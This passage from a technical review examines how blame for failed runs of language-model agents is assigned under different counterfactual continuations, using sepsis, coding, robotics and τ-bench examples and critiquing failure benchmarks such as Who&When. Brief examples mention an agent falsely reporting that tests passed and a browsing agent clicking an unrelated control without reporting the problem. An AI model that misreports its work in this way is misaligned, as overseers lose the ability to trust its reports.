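| Patch instead of rewrite | 0.60 − 0.05 = **0.55** | 0.60 − 0 = **0.60** | **−0.05** |
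| Test instead of skip | 0.10 − 0 = **0.10** | 0 − 0 = **0** | **0.10** |
| Repair instead of submit | 0.20 − 0 = **0.20** | 0.20 − 0 = **0.20** | **0** |

Running the tests scores 0.10, and all of that effect passes through the repair decision. Later decisions slightly reduce the patch's score, because they save 5% of rewrites from failure but don't change the outcome of a patch.

The −0.05 is specific to this log. If the agent had tested and repaired after the rewrite, the direct effect of the patch would be 0.60 − 1 = −0.40. The natural direct effect averages over everything the agent might do after a rewrite, which gives 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.05 × (−0.40) = 0.55. That equals the total effect, so on average none of the effect passes through the later decisions. An analyst who splits a score this way should state whether the direct part refers to one run or to the agent's usual behaviour.

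### Two ways to split the same effect

Let G(x, z) be the chance of success when the agent takes action x at the changed step, but its later actions are those it would have taken after z. With a for the recorded action and b for the replacement, the total effect is G(b, b) − G(a, a). Pearl proves two identities, which amount to splitting this difference in either of two ways:

direct effect first: [G(b, a) − G(a, a)] + [G(b, b) − G(b, a)]

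indirect effect first: [G(a, b) − G(a, a)] + [G(b, b) − G(a, b)]

Both lines are correct, but they can divide the effect differently. For running the tests, the upper line gives 0 + 0.10, as in the table. The lower line starts with an agent that skips the tests but attempts a repair as often as if it had run them. This agent succeeds with probability 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02, so 0.02 of the effect passes through the later decision and the other 0.08 is direct.

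*Longitudinal Mediation Analysis Using Natural Effect Models* (2019) traces this ambiguity to interaction between the action and what follows it. Here the 0.08 appears only when the agent both tests and repairs, so it can be credited to either decision. The claim that all of it passes through the repair holds only on the upper line.

These mixed quantities are hard to measure in patients, because nobody can observe how much aspirin a patient takes when treated, then go back and give the same patient that amount without the treatment. Some statisticians object to the formulas that Pearl uses instead. According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), these formulas depart from the principle that causal claims should reduce to possible experiments. For a software agent, the experiment is possible. The analyst runs the changed replay, saves the later actions, restores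 the state from before the changed step, puts the recorded action back and copies in the saved actions. However, the copied actions may not fit the situation that the recorded action produces.

### Letting some agents respond and not others

When several agents act after the changed step, the analyst can let some of them respond and hold the others to their logged actions. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea in a simulation of sepsis treatment. In each round, an AI recommends one of eight treatments, and a clinician accepts or overrides it. The patient has to survive 20 rounds or recover enough to leave earlier.

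Suppose the AI recommended treatment C and the patient died. A replay in which it recommends treatment E often succeeds. E may be the better treatment, or it may simply have prompted the clinician to override the AI and choose something else. The total effect is the same in either case, so Triantafyllou and colleagues consider it potentially misleading about the AI's accountability. They compare three versions of the run:

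1. In the changed run, the AI recommends E and everybody responds.
2. In the recorded run, the AI recommends C and everybody acts as logged.
3. In the mixed run, the AI still recommends C, the clinician takes the actions from the changed run, and the AI repeats its later recommendations from the log.

The clinician-specific effect is the chance of success in the mixed run minus the outcome of the recorded run. For any group N of agents, the formula is

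ASE_N = E[Y(a, N as in the changed run, others as recorded)] − y

where Y is the outcome of the mixed run.

In the mixed run, the clinician's actions come from a world where the new recommendation has affected the patient. This matters because some clinicians take over whenever the patient is in critical condition, regardless of the AI's advice. A seemingly simpler method would show the clinician the new recommendation, keep its effects on the patient out of the replay, and let the clinician respond live. That method always gives such a clinician an effect of zero, because it removes the changes in the patient's condition that the clinician would have reacted to.

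Triantafyllou and colleagues then looked at actions whose replacement would have raised the chance of success by at least 0.8. The clinician-specific effect of the AI's actions shrank as the simulated clinician's trust in the AI grew, and reached zero for a clinician who never overrode the AI. Even at a trust level of 0.6 out of 1, this effect exceeded 0.75 for nearly 40% of these AI actions. In those cases, changes in the clinician's responses would have produced most of the improvement even if the AI's recommendation had stayed the same.

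### The sepsis case and the 73.5 per cent

A follow-up by Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, divides the whole effect of an action between the agents and the environment. The method keeps the luck of the recorded run, so a replay with nothing changed returns the outcome y. The total effect is then

G(b, b) − y = [G(a, b) − y] + [G(b, b) − G(a, b)]

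The first bracket is the agent-specific effect when the group includes every agent. The second is the effect that passes through the environment, here the patient's condition. This is Pearl's split with the indirect effect first. In the paper, the second part appears as minus the "reverse state-specific effect", because that effect measures what would be lost if the agents responded to the change but the patient's condition did not.

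In the paper's main example, the clinician accepted the AI's recommendation at step 10, the patient received antibiotics and mechanical ventilation, and the treatment failed. In the counterfactual, the clinician overrides the AI at that step and replaces ventilation with vasopressors, which raise blood pressure. The clinician and the AI both respond to the new situation from then on, and the treatment succeeds with probability 0.82.

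To find how much of the effect passes through the agents, the analyst keeps the recorded treatment at step 10 and copies all later decisions from the changed run. This raises the chance of success by 0.374, which Shapley values divide between the clinician and the AI. The remaining 0.446 of the effect passes through the patient's condition.

| Route of the effect | Contribution to success | Share of the total |
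|---|---|---|
| Patient's condition | 0.446 | 54.4% |
| Clinician's later decisions | 0.157 | 19.1% |
| AI's later recommendations | 0.217 | 26.5% |
| Total | 0.82 | 100% |

Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that a clinician should be able to predict how a treatment affects the patient, but perhaps not how the AI will respond, especially if its current version is unfamiliar. On that view, the clinician receives the top two shares, or 73.5% of the blame for not overriding the AI. The other 26.5% is subtracted from the clinician's blame but not assigned to the AI. To judge the AI's recommendation at step 10, an analyst would have to change that recommendation in a separate replay.

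The percentage depends on the order of the split. Putting the direct effect first could change it, just as doing so raises the part of the tests' effect that passes through the repair from 0.02 to 0.10. The percentage also depends on an assumption about how the recorded luck would have affected a different treatment. Triantafyllou and colleagues repeated their wider sepsis experiments with five other versions of that assumption and found a similar average pattern, but that does not establish the exact figure for one patient. People, rather than the calculation, decided that the clinician could not have foreseen the AI's responses, and a clinician who had worked with the same AI for a year would have a weaker excuse.

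### Blame for what a group could have improved

Instead of starting from one action, an analyst can ask how much better an agent's whole policy could have been. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, measure this for any subset S of a team:

Δ_S = max J(new policy for S, current policies for the others) − J(current policies)

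J is the team's expected result. The agents in S act optimally while the others keep their own policies, so the measure combines two of the continuations discussed earlier. Suppose three people with the coding agent's habits each make one of its three decisions. The first could raise the team's success rate from 0.325 to 0.60 by always choosing the patch, and the third could do the same by always attempting a repair. The second could raise it only to 0.35 by always running the tests, because the third would usually ignore the results.

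Such scores don't always add up to the team's loss. In one experiment, four agents could each take an upper or a lower route, and all took the upper one. When the team needed at least one agent on the lower route, any of them could have fixed the problem alone, so each was blamed for the full loss and the total blame was four times the loss. When the team needed two agents on the lower route, no agent could have helped by switching alone, so none received any blame.

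Shapley values avoid both results because they also count what each agent could have added to larger groups. But they can penalise good behaviour. In another test, an agent that could override its partner received more blame for its best response to that partner than for another policy. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no method can meet four conditions at once: blame adds up to the loss, equal contributors receive equal blame, non-contributors receive none, and no agent receives more blame for a policy that improves the team's result.

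Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, seem to take a different approach. When they calculate a group's contribution to a bad outcome, they assume everyone outside the group does their best to prevent it. In their example, two self-driving cars collide at a snowy junction because neither brakes. Braking would have stopped the first car with probability 0.8 and the second with 0.4.

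| What the other car does | Fall in collision risk if car 1 brakes | Fall in collision risk if car 2 brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Drives on | 1 − 0.20 = 0.80 | 1 − 0.60 = 0.40 |
| Brakes | 0.60 − 0.12 = 0.48 | 0.20 − 0.12 = 0.08 |
| Average (Shapley value) | **0.64** | **0.24** |

The Shapley values add up to 0.88, and the other 0.12 is the risk that remains even if both cars brake. The 2021 method gives the same result with Shapley values because it averages over the same two cases. Without them, it would use only the top row, and the blame would add up to 1.20. Under either method, the first car gets more blame, even though both cars did the same thing, because it was better able to stop.

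### Responsibility only for those who could have guaranteed a better outcome

Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, use a stricter standard, under which an agent is responsible only if it had an action that would have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. In their example, a driver brakes at a yellow light and is hit by a lorry too heavy to stop in time. The lorry driver could not have avoided the collision by braking, but the first driver could have avoided it by continuing. The first driver is therefore responsible, although he was trying to obey the law.

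Under this standard, sometimes nobody is responsible. In many US states, a prisoner on death row can receive clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. If both refuse and the prisoner turns out to be innocent, each can point out that the other's refusal alone was enough for the execution to go ahead. Jiang and Naumov call this a responsibility gap. The gap remains even when the board decides first, because the board cannot guarantee clemency and the governor cannot overrule its refusal.

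The order of decisions can also determine who is responsible. In another example, a dance team of one woman and two men must send a man and a woman in matching colours to an opening ceremony, and all three arrive in different colours. If they chose independently, nobody could have guaranteed a match. The woman alone is responsible if she chose last, knowing what the men were wearing, while both men are responsible if she chose first.

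The coding run also has a responsibility gap if people are responsible only when they could have made success certain. The first person's patch might have failed, the second person's tests would have been useless without a repair, and the third person's untested repair would probably have failed. If the second person had run the tests and the third had still submitted, the third would have been solely responsible. By skipping the tests, the second person therefore removed the only responsibility anyone could have had. This standard suits an investigator who wants to avoid blaming anyone for trusting a colleague, but it is poorly suited to finding out what a team should change.

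### Effects that pass through another's free choice

The law gives some support for excluding effects that pass through someone else's decision. A person who causes an accident is generally not liable for further harm that results from another adult's voluntary, informed decision. The usual reason is that holding one person liable for damage that another caused would be unfair. The sepsis simulation gives a similar reason for caution, since an AI's recommendation can look good in a replay only because it provoked the clinician into choosing a different treatment.

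The rule has limits. A foreseeable reaction usually does not end the first person's liability, and neither does a decision that was not fully voluntary. In 2008 the House of Lords held a company liable for the suicide of a man who had become severely depressed after an accident for which it was responsible. By analogy, if one agent falsely reports that all tests passed and a second agent then submits the code, the resulting failure is still attributable to the false report because the second agent's decision was not informed.

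Some agents affect the world only through other agents. Triantafyllou and colleagues tested a team in which a language model, the planner, instructed two simulated robots to collect and deliver objects. Forcing one robot to pick up a green object instead of a pink one had the same total effect as forcing the planner to tell the robot to do so. But the planner's entire effect passed through the robot's response, while part of the robot's effect passed through the environment. If we never counted effects that pass through other agents, we couldn't blame a planner for a bad instruction.

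The decomposition itself partly has this problem. When the researchers changed the robot's choice, the planner responded by sending the robot to a different destination. The decomposition gave that response no share of the effect and attributed everything that passed through the agents to the robot's movements. A planner's score of zero may therefore mean only that another agent carried out its instructions.

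The objection about other people's choices is weaker when one agent makes every decision in the run. If the coding agent skips the tests and later submits the code, no one else is to blame for submitting it, and the agent's later choice doesn't excuse the earlier one. The sepsis calculation likewise includes the clinician's own later decisions in the 73.5%. An analyst may still want to separate the agent's direct effect from what passes through its later decisions, because a developer could correct either one.

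## What failure benchmarks for language-model agents assume about later steps

Researchers usually test whether a method identifies the right step by comparing its output with a benchmark of failed runs in which someone has labelled the step at fault. Most of these benchmarks label the decisive error, a step whose correction turns the failure into a success. Whether a correction does that depends on the later steps, and researchers have made different assumptions about those steps, often while citing the same definition.

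### One definition and its variants

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, which introduced the Who&When benchmark in 2025, defines a decisive error as a mistake whose correction makes the run succeed. To test a suspected mistake, the analyst replaces it with a correct action and keeps the earlier steps as they were, while the later actions "are adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". If a run contains several decisive errors, the analyst attributes the failure to the earliest.

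Guaranteeing that later actions are correct is close to assuming optimal continuation. The guarantee could also mean only that later actions must be consistent with the corrected step, for instance by using a corrected figure. But it doesn't limit how much they may improve on what the agent would have done.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) say in *AgenTracer* that they follow this definition, but they replace the mistake with a perfect action and the system simulates all the later steps again, so the agents can make new mistakes or repeat old ones. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) also cite Who&When in *ReCast* but rerun the system from the corrected step. The definition in *Who Broke the System?*, mentioned earlier, is the most explicit because it specifies that the agents keep their old policies. All three papers use versions of own-policy continuation.

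Other definitions don't specify how the run continues after the changed step. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, let the later execution "unfold accordingly", which could describe either continuation. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CORRECT*, replace the mistaken step in their formula but don't say what happens after it. They also describe decisive errors as ones that make success impossible. This is stricter than requiring that correcting the error would have saved the run, because an agent can often recover from such an error.

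Which step of the coding agent's failed run is to blame depends on the version used, and each step is to blame under one of them. As before, the step to blame is skipping the tests if the later steps are assumed to be correct, and the rewrite if the agent's own policy generates them. If it is instead the step that makes success impossible for any agent, it is the last one, submitting the code unrepaired.

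### Two fatal errors in one run

Suppose an agent has to report this year's sales in euros. At step 4 it downloads last year's figures, and at step 9 it applies the wrong exchange rate. Neither mistake influences the other, each alone makes the report wrong, and the agent cannot undo either later.

| Later steps | Only step 4 corrected | Only step 9 corrected | Decisive error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made correct | Succeeds | Fails | Step 4 |
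| Agent decides again and picks the wrong rate with probability q | Succeeds with probability 1 − q | Fails | Step 4 or none |
| Copied from the log | Fails | Fails | None |

Suppose an agent makes a mistake at step 4 that puts wrong figures in its report, then picks the wrong exchange rate at step 9. If someone corrects step 4 and every step after it, the run succeeds, so step 4 is the decisive error. Step 9 is not decisive, because correcting it leaves the wrong figures in the report. If the agent instead continues on its own after step 4 is corrected and picks the wrong rate again, the run still fails, and neither error counts as decisive. If it picks the wrong rate 80% of the time, one replay in five succeeds on average, so whether step 4 is labeled decisive depends on how many replays the analyst runs.

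Such runs seem to be fairly common. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model examine 95 failed runs, 88 of them from Who&When. In 34 runs, the model recorded a second, causally independent fault that also reached the final failure. In eight of those runs, the second fault was in the software around the agents, which leaves 26. The count is rough because they did not measure how well human annotators agree with the model.

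Some datasets leave out the runs on which the definitions disagree. Zhang and colleagues include a failed run only if correcting one step rescues it, which tends to exclude runs where the agent keeps repeating another fatal error. In *SearchAuditor*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 1,243 failed runs by web-search agents. They discarded any run with several independent errors of similar weight if no single decision clearly started the failure.

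### How researchers produce the labels

Three experts on AI agents labelled the 184 runs in Who&When by reading the logs, which took them about 84 hours. Each labelled a third of the runs and marked the labels they were unsure of, between 15% and 30% depending on the expert. They discussed these until all three agreed, then checked one another's work. They did not replay the runs, so each label rests on their judgement of what would have happened after a correction. When several agents had made mistakes, the experts also had to choose the most severe mistake, which is not always the earliest.

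Zhang and colleagues automated the work by giving a language model the failed run, any error messages and the correct solution, and having it propose a small correction to each step in turn. They reran the system after each correction and blamed the first step whose correction led to a successful rerun. (The formula in their definition swaps success and failure, but their text and algorithm match this description.) The corrections should not reveal the complete solution, but they can contain information that the agent lacked, such as which web page to open. An early step may then look decisive because of the hint.

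This algorithm tries each correction once and has no same-action replay. The table shows it applied to the coding agent's failed run, with the choice of branch name as an extra step at the start. It also shows Bonagiri and colleagues' rule, under which a step is responsible if any of three proposed corrections works. In both cases the coding agent makes the later decisions itself, and the three corrections at each step are equally good.

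| Corrected step | One rerun succeeds | At least one of three succeeds | Blamed by a search from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different branch name | 0.325 | 0.692 | 0.325 |
| Patch instead of rewrite | 0.600 | 0.936 | 0.405 |
| Test instead of skip | 0.100 | 0.271 | 0.027 |
| Repair instead of submit | 0.200 | 0.488 | 0.049 |
| No step blamed | | | 0.194 |

The search attributes the failure to the harmless branch name about a third of the time, and the rule of three counts it as responsible 69% of the time. Bonagiri and colleagues have two other models criticise each attribution, but if correcting the step worked, it is enough for one of them to agree with 50% confidence, even if the other disagrees.

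Bonagiri and colleagues executed the corrected runs only for a set of Python programming tasks. For mathematics, question answering and medical browsing, they had a model predict whether the corrected run would succeed. These predictions account for 354 of the 555 failures they count as repaired. In those cases, the continuation exists only in the model's prediction, which may be based on the agent's usual behaviour or on something better.

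Researchers also create labelled failures by planting errors. Zhang and colleagues take a successful run, corrupt one action and rerun the later steps. If the new run fails, they treat the corrupted action as the decisive error by definition. But if the agent succeeds from that point only 60% of the time even with its original action, a harmless change will appear to cause a failure in 40% of reruns. Yu and colleagues planted errors in more than 2,000 runs, and human experts mistook 47.1% of the planted failures they saw for genuine ones. This is good evidence that the errors look natural, but not that correcting them would rescue the runs.

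*Who Broke the System?* clearly defines a replay but does not run it. A language model reads the log and estimates which correction would have worked, and the paper measures the model's accuracy against the Who&When labels. The model looks for a step whose correction would help agents that continue as before, but the labels assume that the agents continue correctly.

In one of the paper's examples, a team of agents estimates earnings from collecting bottles. One agent repeatedly fails to find the price on Wikipedia, and another then assumes a price. The paper calls this assumption the earliest decisive error. But if a better search would have found the price, correcting the search might also have made the run succeed, and only a replay could show whether it would.

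### Blaming the earliest error

Early mistakes often cause later ones, so it seems sensible to blame the earliest decisive error. The effect of this rule depends heavily on what the agent does after the changed step.

If the later steps are always correct, the rule blames the first mistake in the run, even if the agents later noticed and repaired it. Leaving chance aside, correct actions lead to success from any point where success is still possible, so correcting any mistake up to and including the one that makes success impossible would make the run succeed, and the rule chooses the earliest such mistake. The verdict therefore depends on what the annotator counts as a mistake, and imagining a corrected run adds nothing to it. Regret avoids this problem, because a mistake that the agent could still fully repair has a regret of 0.

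Own-policy continuation favours early steps for a different reason: a rerun from an early step resamples all the later decisions. Suppose an agent succeeds in 10% of its attempts, and ten harmless steps come before its real mistake. A search that tries one correction per step will blame one of the harmless steps 65% of the time. Shah's rule of blaming the latest step that still matters is meant to prevent this. An analyst who uses that rule and one who uses the search can therefore blame steps at opposite ends of the run, even with the same reruns.

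Replaying the recorded actions after a correction usually leaves fewer early steps as candidates for the decisive error. An early correction succeeds only if every later action in the log happens to suit the new situation, which becomes less likely as the number of later actions grows. If the agent instead does nothing after the correction, a long task usually stays unfinished unless the corrected step was near the end. In either case, the earliest decisive error may be a late step, or there may be none.

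Liang and colleagues use a standard between the agent's own policy and perfect play. They label the earliest decision that establishes the failure, provided that correcting it would have made the right answer attainable under "competent subsequent search". This is a loose reference policy, since it specifies a level of skill but no particular searcher. A language model first suggested candidate steps in each run, and one human annotator then chose the label.

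They also tell the models that audit these runs to count a step as decisive even if the agent could have recovered afterwards, because "almost every failed trajectory could in principle have been rescued later". The guide for human annotators also asks for the earliest harmful commitment but doesn't include this instruction about recovery. The data make the claim about rescue plausible. In about a fifth of the runs, the agent had already retrieved a text containing the correct answer by the time of the critical step, and on average agents made 16.7 more tool calls after that step. Many of these errors would not count as decisive if a decisive error had to make success impossible, as Yu and colleagues put it.

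Wang and colleagues distinguish the decisive step from the origin of an error, which is the earliest point where something goes wrong that eventually leads to the failure. In the 88 Who&When runs, the origin coincided with the labelled step 40 times and came before it 37 times, by a median of three steps. In those 37 runs, the agents' plan or list of facts usually already contained a wrong assumption, and an agent only acted on it at the labelled step.

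Wang and colleagues see no conflict, because the origin and the decisive step are answers to different questions. But if the later steps are correct, removing the wrong assumption would also have saved the run, so under the benchmark's rule the assumption should have received the label. Perhaps the experts did not consider it a mistake, or they imagined agents that would still have gone wrong at the later step.

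In the other 11 runs, the origin came after the labelled step. In most of them, the label marked a real error that the agents later repaired, and the failure came from a different error that they never corrected. A rule of labelling the first mistake would produce labels like these.

### Doubtful labels

In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed the labels of 29 Who&When runs on tasks from GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants. They considered 14 of the labels uncertain, for reasons that sometimes overlapped. In nine runs, the system had made several separate attempts at the task, each with its own possible errors. In five, the problem was coordination between agents, so blaming either agent alone seemed arbitrary. In seven, Ma and colleagues found no clear error at the labelled step.

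In one of these runs, the system made four attempts at the task, including one that scrolled through a website and one that used a calendar. During the calendar attempt, the coordinating agent told the browsing agent to click a control that did not exist, and the browsing agent clicked an unrelated one instead of reporting the problem. Correcting any of the four attempts might have saved the run. If the later steps are correct, the earliest rule always selects the first attempt as the cause of failure, even though the system had abandoned that attempt and its errors may not have affected the final result.

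Ma and colleagues therefore split each run into its attempts, propose a correction for each attempt and rerun the system from the corrected point. The rerun shows what happens after the correction, which the annotators had to guess. But because the system makes its own later decisions, the rerun tests only whether the error is decisive under own-policy continuation. If the run fails again, the Who&When label may still be right by the benchmark's definition.

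Wang and colleagues also searched the text of all 184 logs and found that in 26 of the 58 runs from the hand-built system, the model provider's content filter had blocked a request from the coordinating agent and stopped the run. In 25 of these, the experiment software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Annotators blamed an agent other than the coordinator in 21 of those 25. An annotator who imagines correct later steps can overlook the crash because the imagined run never reaches it. In a live replay, the filter might block the same request again, in which case correcting the blamed agent would not help.

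### Accuracy on Who&When in 2026

The best methods now match the Who&When labels far more often than the 14.2% reported in 2025. By October 2026, Liao and colleagues had reached 50.0% on runs from automatically generated systems and 32.8% on runs from the hand-built one. Jin and colleagues reached 45.4% and 33.3%. The method of Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, described earlier, scored slightly higher on the hand-built system, at 34.5%, but that system has only 58 runs, so the three methods differ by about one run.

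Part of the improvement comes from following the annotators' conventions more closely. When Ma and colleagues numbered the steps in the log and added a short reminder of the annotators' guidance to the prompt, GPT-4o's accuracy on the hand-built system rose from 6% to 24% in a test where it also saw the correct answers. When several corrections seem able to save a run, the model that Liao and colleagues use applies preset principles, such as blaming the step that introduced an error rather than the steps that passed it on. Such principles help predict which step an expert would choose, but they don't show what the agents would have done after a correction.

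Accuracy also depends on how clear the labels are. Among the GAIA runs that Ma and colleagues reviewed, GPT-4o matched 44% of the labels they considered certain and 24% of the uncertain ones. GPT-5 matched 53% and 7%, respectively. These figures are imprecise because each group had only about 15 runs. A model that disagrees with an uncertain label has not necessarily made a mistake.

Jin and colleagues report much higher accuracy on two newer collections, 91.4% on Who&When Pro and 84.1% on AFTraj-2K. For these they trained their method on other runs from the same collection, while for the original Who&When they used their own training set. Who&When Pro also seems easier, since a randomly chosen step is right 25.7% of the time there, compared with 5.8% on the hand-built runs in Who&When. The higher scores may therefore come as much from familiar labels and fewer candidate steps as from better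 diagnosis of why agents fail.

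## How far the blamed step moves when the continuation changes

The coding example shows that changing the continuation can change which step is blamed. Because its agent is invented, the example can't show how often this happens in practice or how far apart the blamed steps are. Measuring that requires restarting the same failed runs from the same points and changing only the continuation. Existing experiments cover parts of this comparison, mostly with one or two continuations at a time.

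### The last point from which a robot could recover

*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) restarted failed runs of a simulated robot arm controlled by OpenVLA-OFT, which turns camera images and written instructions into movements. It saved the complete state every eight steps and tried two continuations from each saved point. In one, the robot's own policy carried on. In the other, the robot first followed a fixed recovery routine of 20 or 30 steps, in which it paused, in some cases lowered the arm and released its grip, and then pulled back. Its own policy then took over again, so the second continuation is a reference policy only at the beginning.

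A saved point counted as recoverable if the chance of success from there was at least one half. Because each point had only four to 16 continuations, this chance was estimated cautiously, using the 25th percentile of the success rates plausible given the results instead of the raw success rate. By this criterion, three successes in four are enough, and so are ten in 16. The last recoverable point in a run resembles the point of no return in the coding experiments, so an analyst would look just after it to find where the run was lost.

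| Continuation | Failures with a recoverable point | Median position of the last one |
|---|---|---|
| Own policy | 14 of 66 | Step 44 |
| Recovery routine, then own policy | 33 of 66 | Step 64 |

The two medians cover different sets of failures, so the 20-step difference between them does not measure how far the point moved. Thirteen failures had a recoverable point under both continuations. In these runs, the routine shifted the last recoverable point by a median of 40 steps, making it later in 11 and earlier in two. Another 20 failures had a recoverable point only with the routine, so no shift could be measured for them. Changing the criterion also changes which failures the median covers. Raising the required chance of success from 0.3 to 0.5 cannot make the last recoverable point later in any single run, but the median rose from step 40 to step 44 because four failures no longer had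 such a point.

The figure of 14 also depends on small random disturbances that Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues added to the arm's movements so that continuations from the same point would differ. Without these disturbances, the robot's own policy repeated the original run, so it never succeeded in the 61 failures where they could check this. With the routine, 31 of the 61 still had a recoverable point.

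The routine did not always help. With a second controller, π0.5, 25 of 55 failures had a recoverable point under each continuation, but the median recoverable point was step 90 with the robot's own policy and step 70 with the routine. In two tests with a weakened version of the first controller, the routine reduced the number of recoverable failures from 50 to 43 out of 51 in one test and from 51 to 41 out of 87 in the other. Interrupting a robot that would have recovered by itself can do harm, so the results with a recovery routine are not an upper limit on what the agent could have achieved.

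### Failures that stay recoverable until the agent stops

A test in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* comes close to optimal continuation. It uses failed runs from τ-bench, where an agent serves simulated airline and retail customers by changing records in a database. The benchmark supplies the correct changes for each task. At every point in a failed run, the software applies these changes to the database as it stood then and checks whether the result matches the target. If the result matches before a step but not after it, that step made the goal unreachable.

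Only 66 of 596 failures by a small Llama model had such a step. The share was 36.4% in the airline tasks and 2.3% in the retail tasks. In other settings, it ranged from 7.6% for a coding agent to 87.4% for GPT-4.1 on telephone-support tasks. The share also depended on the agent. On one set of airline tasks, it was 35.3% for the Llama model and zero for a Mistral model.

In the other 530 failures, the agent stopped too early, often by handing the customer over to a human. It had done no lasting damage, and the correct changes would still have worked. The paper concludes that these failures have no decisive step and, by convention, labels the point where the agent gave up.

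Regret gives a reason for this convention. If a perfect agent could have succeeded from every state in the run, no step before the end has any regret, and the decision to stop has a regret of 1. Optimal continuation therefore puts all the blame on the last decision in about nine tenths of these failures. This is correct, but the developer learns only that the agent should have kept going, not what made it give up. Own-policy replay might trace the failure to an earlier step, such as an empty search after which this agent usually gives up. The test never restarts the agent, so it can't show how often that happens.

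In the runs where a step could be verified to have done lasting damage and positions could be compared, that step came 42% of the way through on average. The labels based on giving up came much later, at 84% to 100%.

The test can err in either direction compared with true optimal continuation. It can count a run as lost too soon, because a perfect agent might undo an earlier mistake before making the correct changes. It can also count a run as recoverable when it was not, because it doesn't account for how many steps remain or whether the agent could still have found out what the customer wanted. The coding agent's share depended heavily on how the test was defined. It was 7.6% when the test was whether the repaired program passed its checks, and 52.4% when a run counted as lost once the standard fix no longer applied to the files the agent had edited.

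### How many failures a rerun fixes by itself

Own-policy experiments need a same-action replay to show how much success the correction added. Huang and colleagues replayed 50 failed runs in each of seven combinations of agent team and task. They restored the state before a faulty step, then ran the agents both with the original step and with a correction written by another model. The table shows the share of failures that became successes.

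| Agent team and tasks | Step kept | Step corrected | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT, exam questions (MMLU) | 1.0% | 47.2% | +46.2 |
| MathChat, exam questions (MMLU) | 1.0% | 42.0% | +41.0 |
| ChatDev, exam questions (MMLU) | 8.0% | 35.8% | +27.8 |
| MathChat, olympiad problems | 28.0% | 51.0% | +23.0 |
| MathChat, school mathematics (GSMPlus) | 42.1% | 49.4% | +7.3 |
| Magentic-One, assistant tasks (GAIA) | 2.7% | 7.6% | +4.9 |
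| MrlX, web research | 9.5% | 5.8% | −3.7 |

In the last three rows, the 95% interval for the difference includes zero. The success rate after a correction is a poor guide to the difference. MathChat succeeded in 42.0% of corrected runs on exam questions and 49.4% on school mathematics, but the correction accounted for nearly all of the first figure and little of the second. An analyst also can't subtract a fixed amount for luck, because MathChat's success rate without a correction ranged from 1.0% to 42.1%.

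Successful runs also often fail when replayed with nothing changed. In Huang and colleagues' tests, only 36.7% of Magentic-One's successful runs and 40.2% of MrlX's succeeded again. A failure after a planted error is therefore weak evidence that the error caused it.

DoVer, a method by Ma and colleagues, corrects each attempt within a failed run. With Magentic-One, 17.6% of reruns succeeded on each of two sets of tasks from Who&When, and 27.5% succeeded on a set of easier GAIA tasks. With MathChat on GSMPlus, 49.0% succeeded. Ma and colleagues did not report a same-action replay.

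Ma and colleagues' 49% is almost the same as the 49.4% that Huang and colleagues found with corrections on GSMPlus, where 42.1% succeeded without any. If the same were true of Ma and colleagues' runs, most of their successes would have happened without a correction. The comparison is loose, because Ma and colleagues used GPT-4o, and Huang and colleagues generated new runs with a different model where they had too few successes or failures. On GAIA, the rate without a correction was only 2.7%, so subtracting a control might have lowered the 17.6% and 27.5% only slightly.

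DoVer's repair rates show how often a corrected rerun completes the task, but not how often the corrected step was at fault. Ma and colleagues count a diagnosis as validated if at least two of three reruns succeed. If each rerun had a 42.1% chance of success without any correction, a correction that had no effect would pass this test 38% of the time.

In a comparison with DoVer, two methods that give the agents criticism after they finish rescued none of 26 failed GAIA tasks. But those methods continue from the end of the run, so the comparison does not show what restarting from the middle would achieve by itself.

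### Corrections that depend on the agent's next decisions

Canale and Soulis subtract the same-action success rate when they calculate their score. In their main test, thirteen language models each read 62 failed back-office runs and proposed one replacement action per run. Grok 4.7 scored highest, at 51.3 points, and the lowest score was 32.3. No difference between two models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

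The experiment used failures that a restart seldom fixed. The agent succeeded only 3.5% of the time on average when restarted at its first irreversible action, such as a refund, but 27.7% of the time when restarted at a randomly chosen step with its original action. This may be because many random steps come before the first irreversible action, when the agent is still gathering information and has more decisions to remake. Without the control, a diagnosis that picked a step at random and changed nothing would have scored 27.7 points.

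More than half of the valid corrections (419 of 792) made the agent read something it had skipped, such as a policy or an order. These raised its success rate by 41.1 points on average because the agent could respond to what it read. Reading does not change the shop's records, and the simulated shop is deterministic, so repeating the later actions from the log would have led to the same failure and a score of 0 for every one of these corrections.

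One run shows how this can change which step is blamed. The agent had to pay compensation for late deliveries and email the customer, and the only fault the checker found was in the email. Most models replaced the email, at step 43. The best replacements succeeded in all five continuations, compared with one of five for the original email. Two models instead had the agent look up an order at step 34, which succeeded in three of five continuations, compared with none for the original action.

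Under own-policy continuation, both steps therefore receive blame, and a rule that picks the earliest step whose correction helps would choose step 34. Under recorded-action replay, the lookup at step 34 would achieve nothing, but the new email at step 43 would succeed because the only logged call after it is the one that ends the task. The same rule would then choose step 43.

Correcting the last step is often not enough in these runs. When Canale and Soulis forced GPT-6.1 Sol to change the final action, its score fell from 45.2 to 28.1 points. In τ-bench, by contrast, the final decision is the blamed step in most failures when the continuation is optimal. The tasks and agents also differ, so we cannot tell how much of the difference comes from the continuation.

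### Where a computer-use agent should resume

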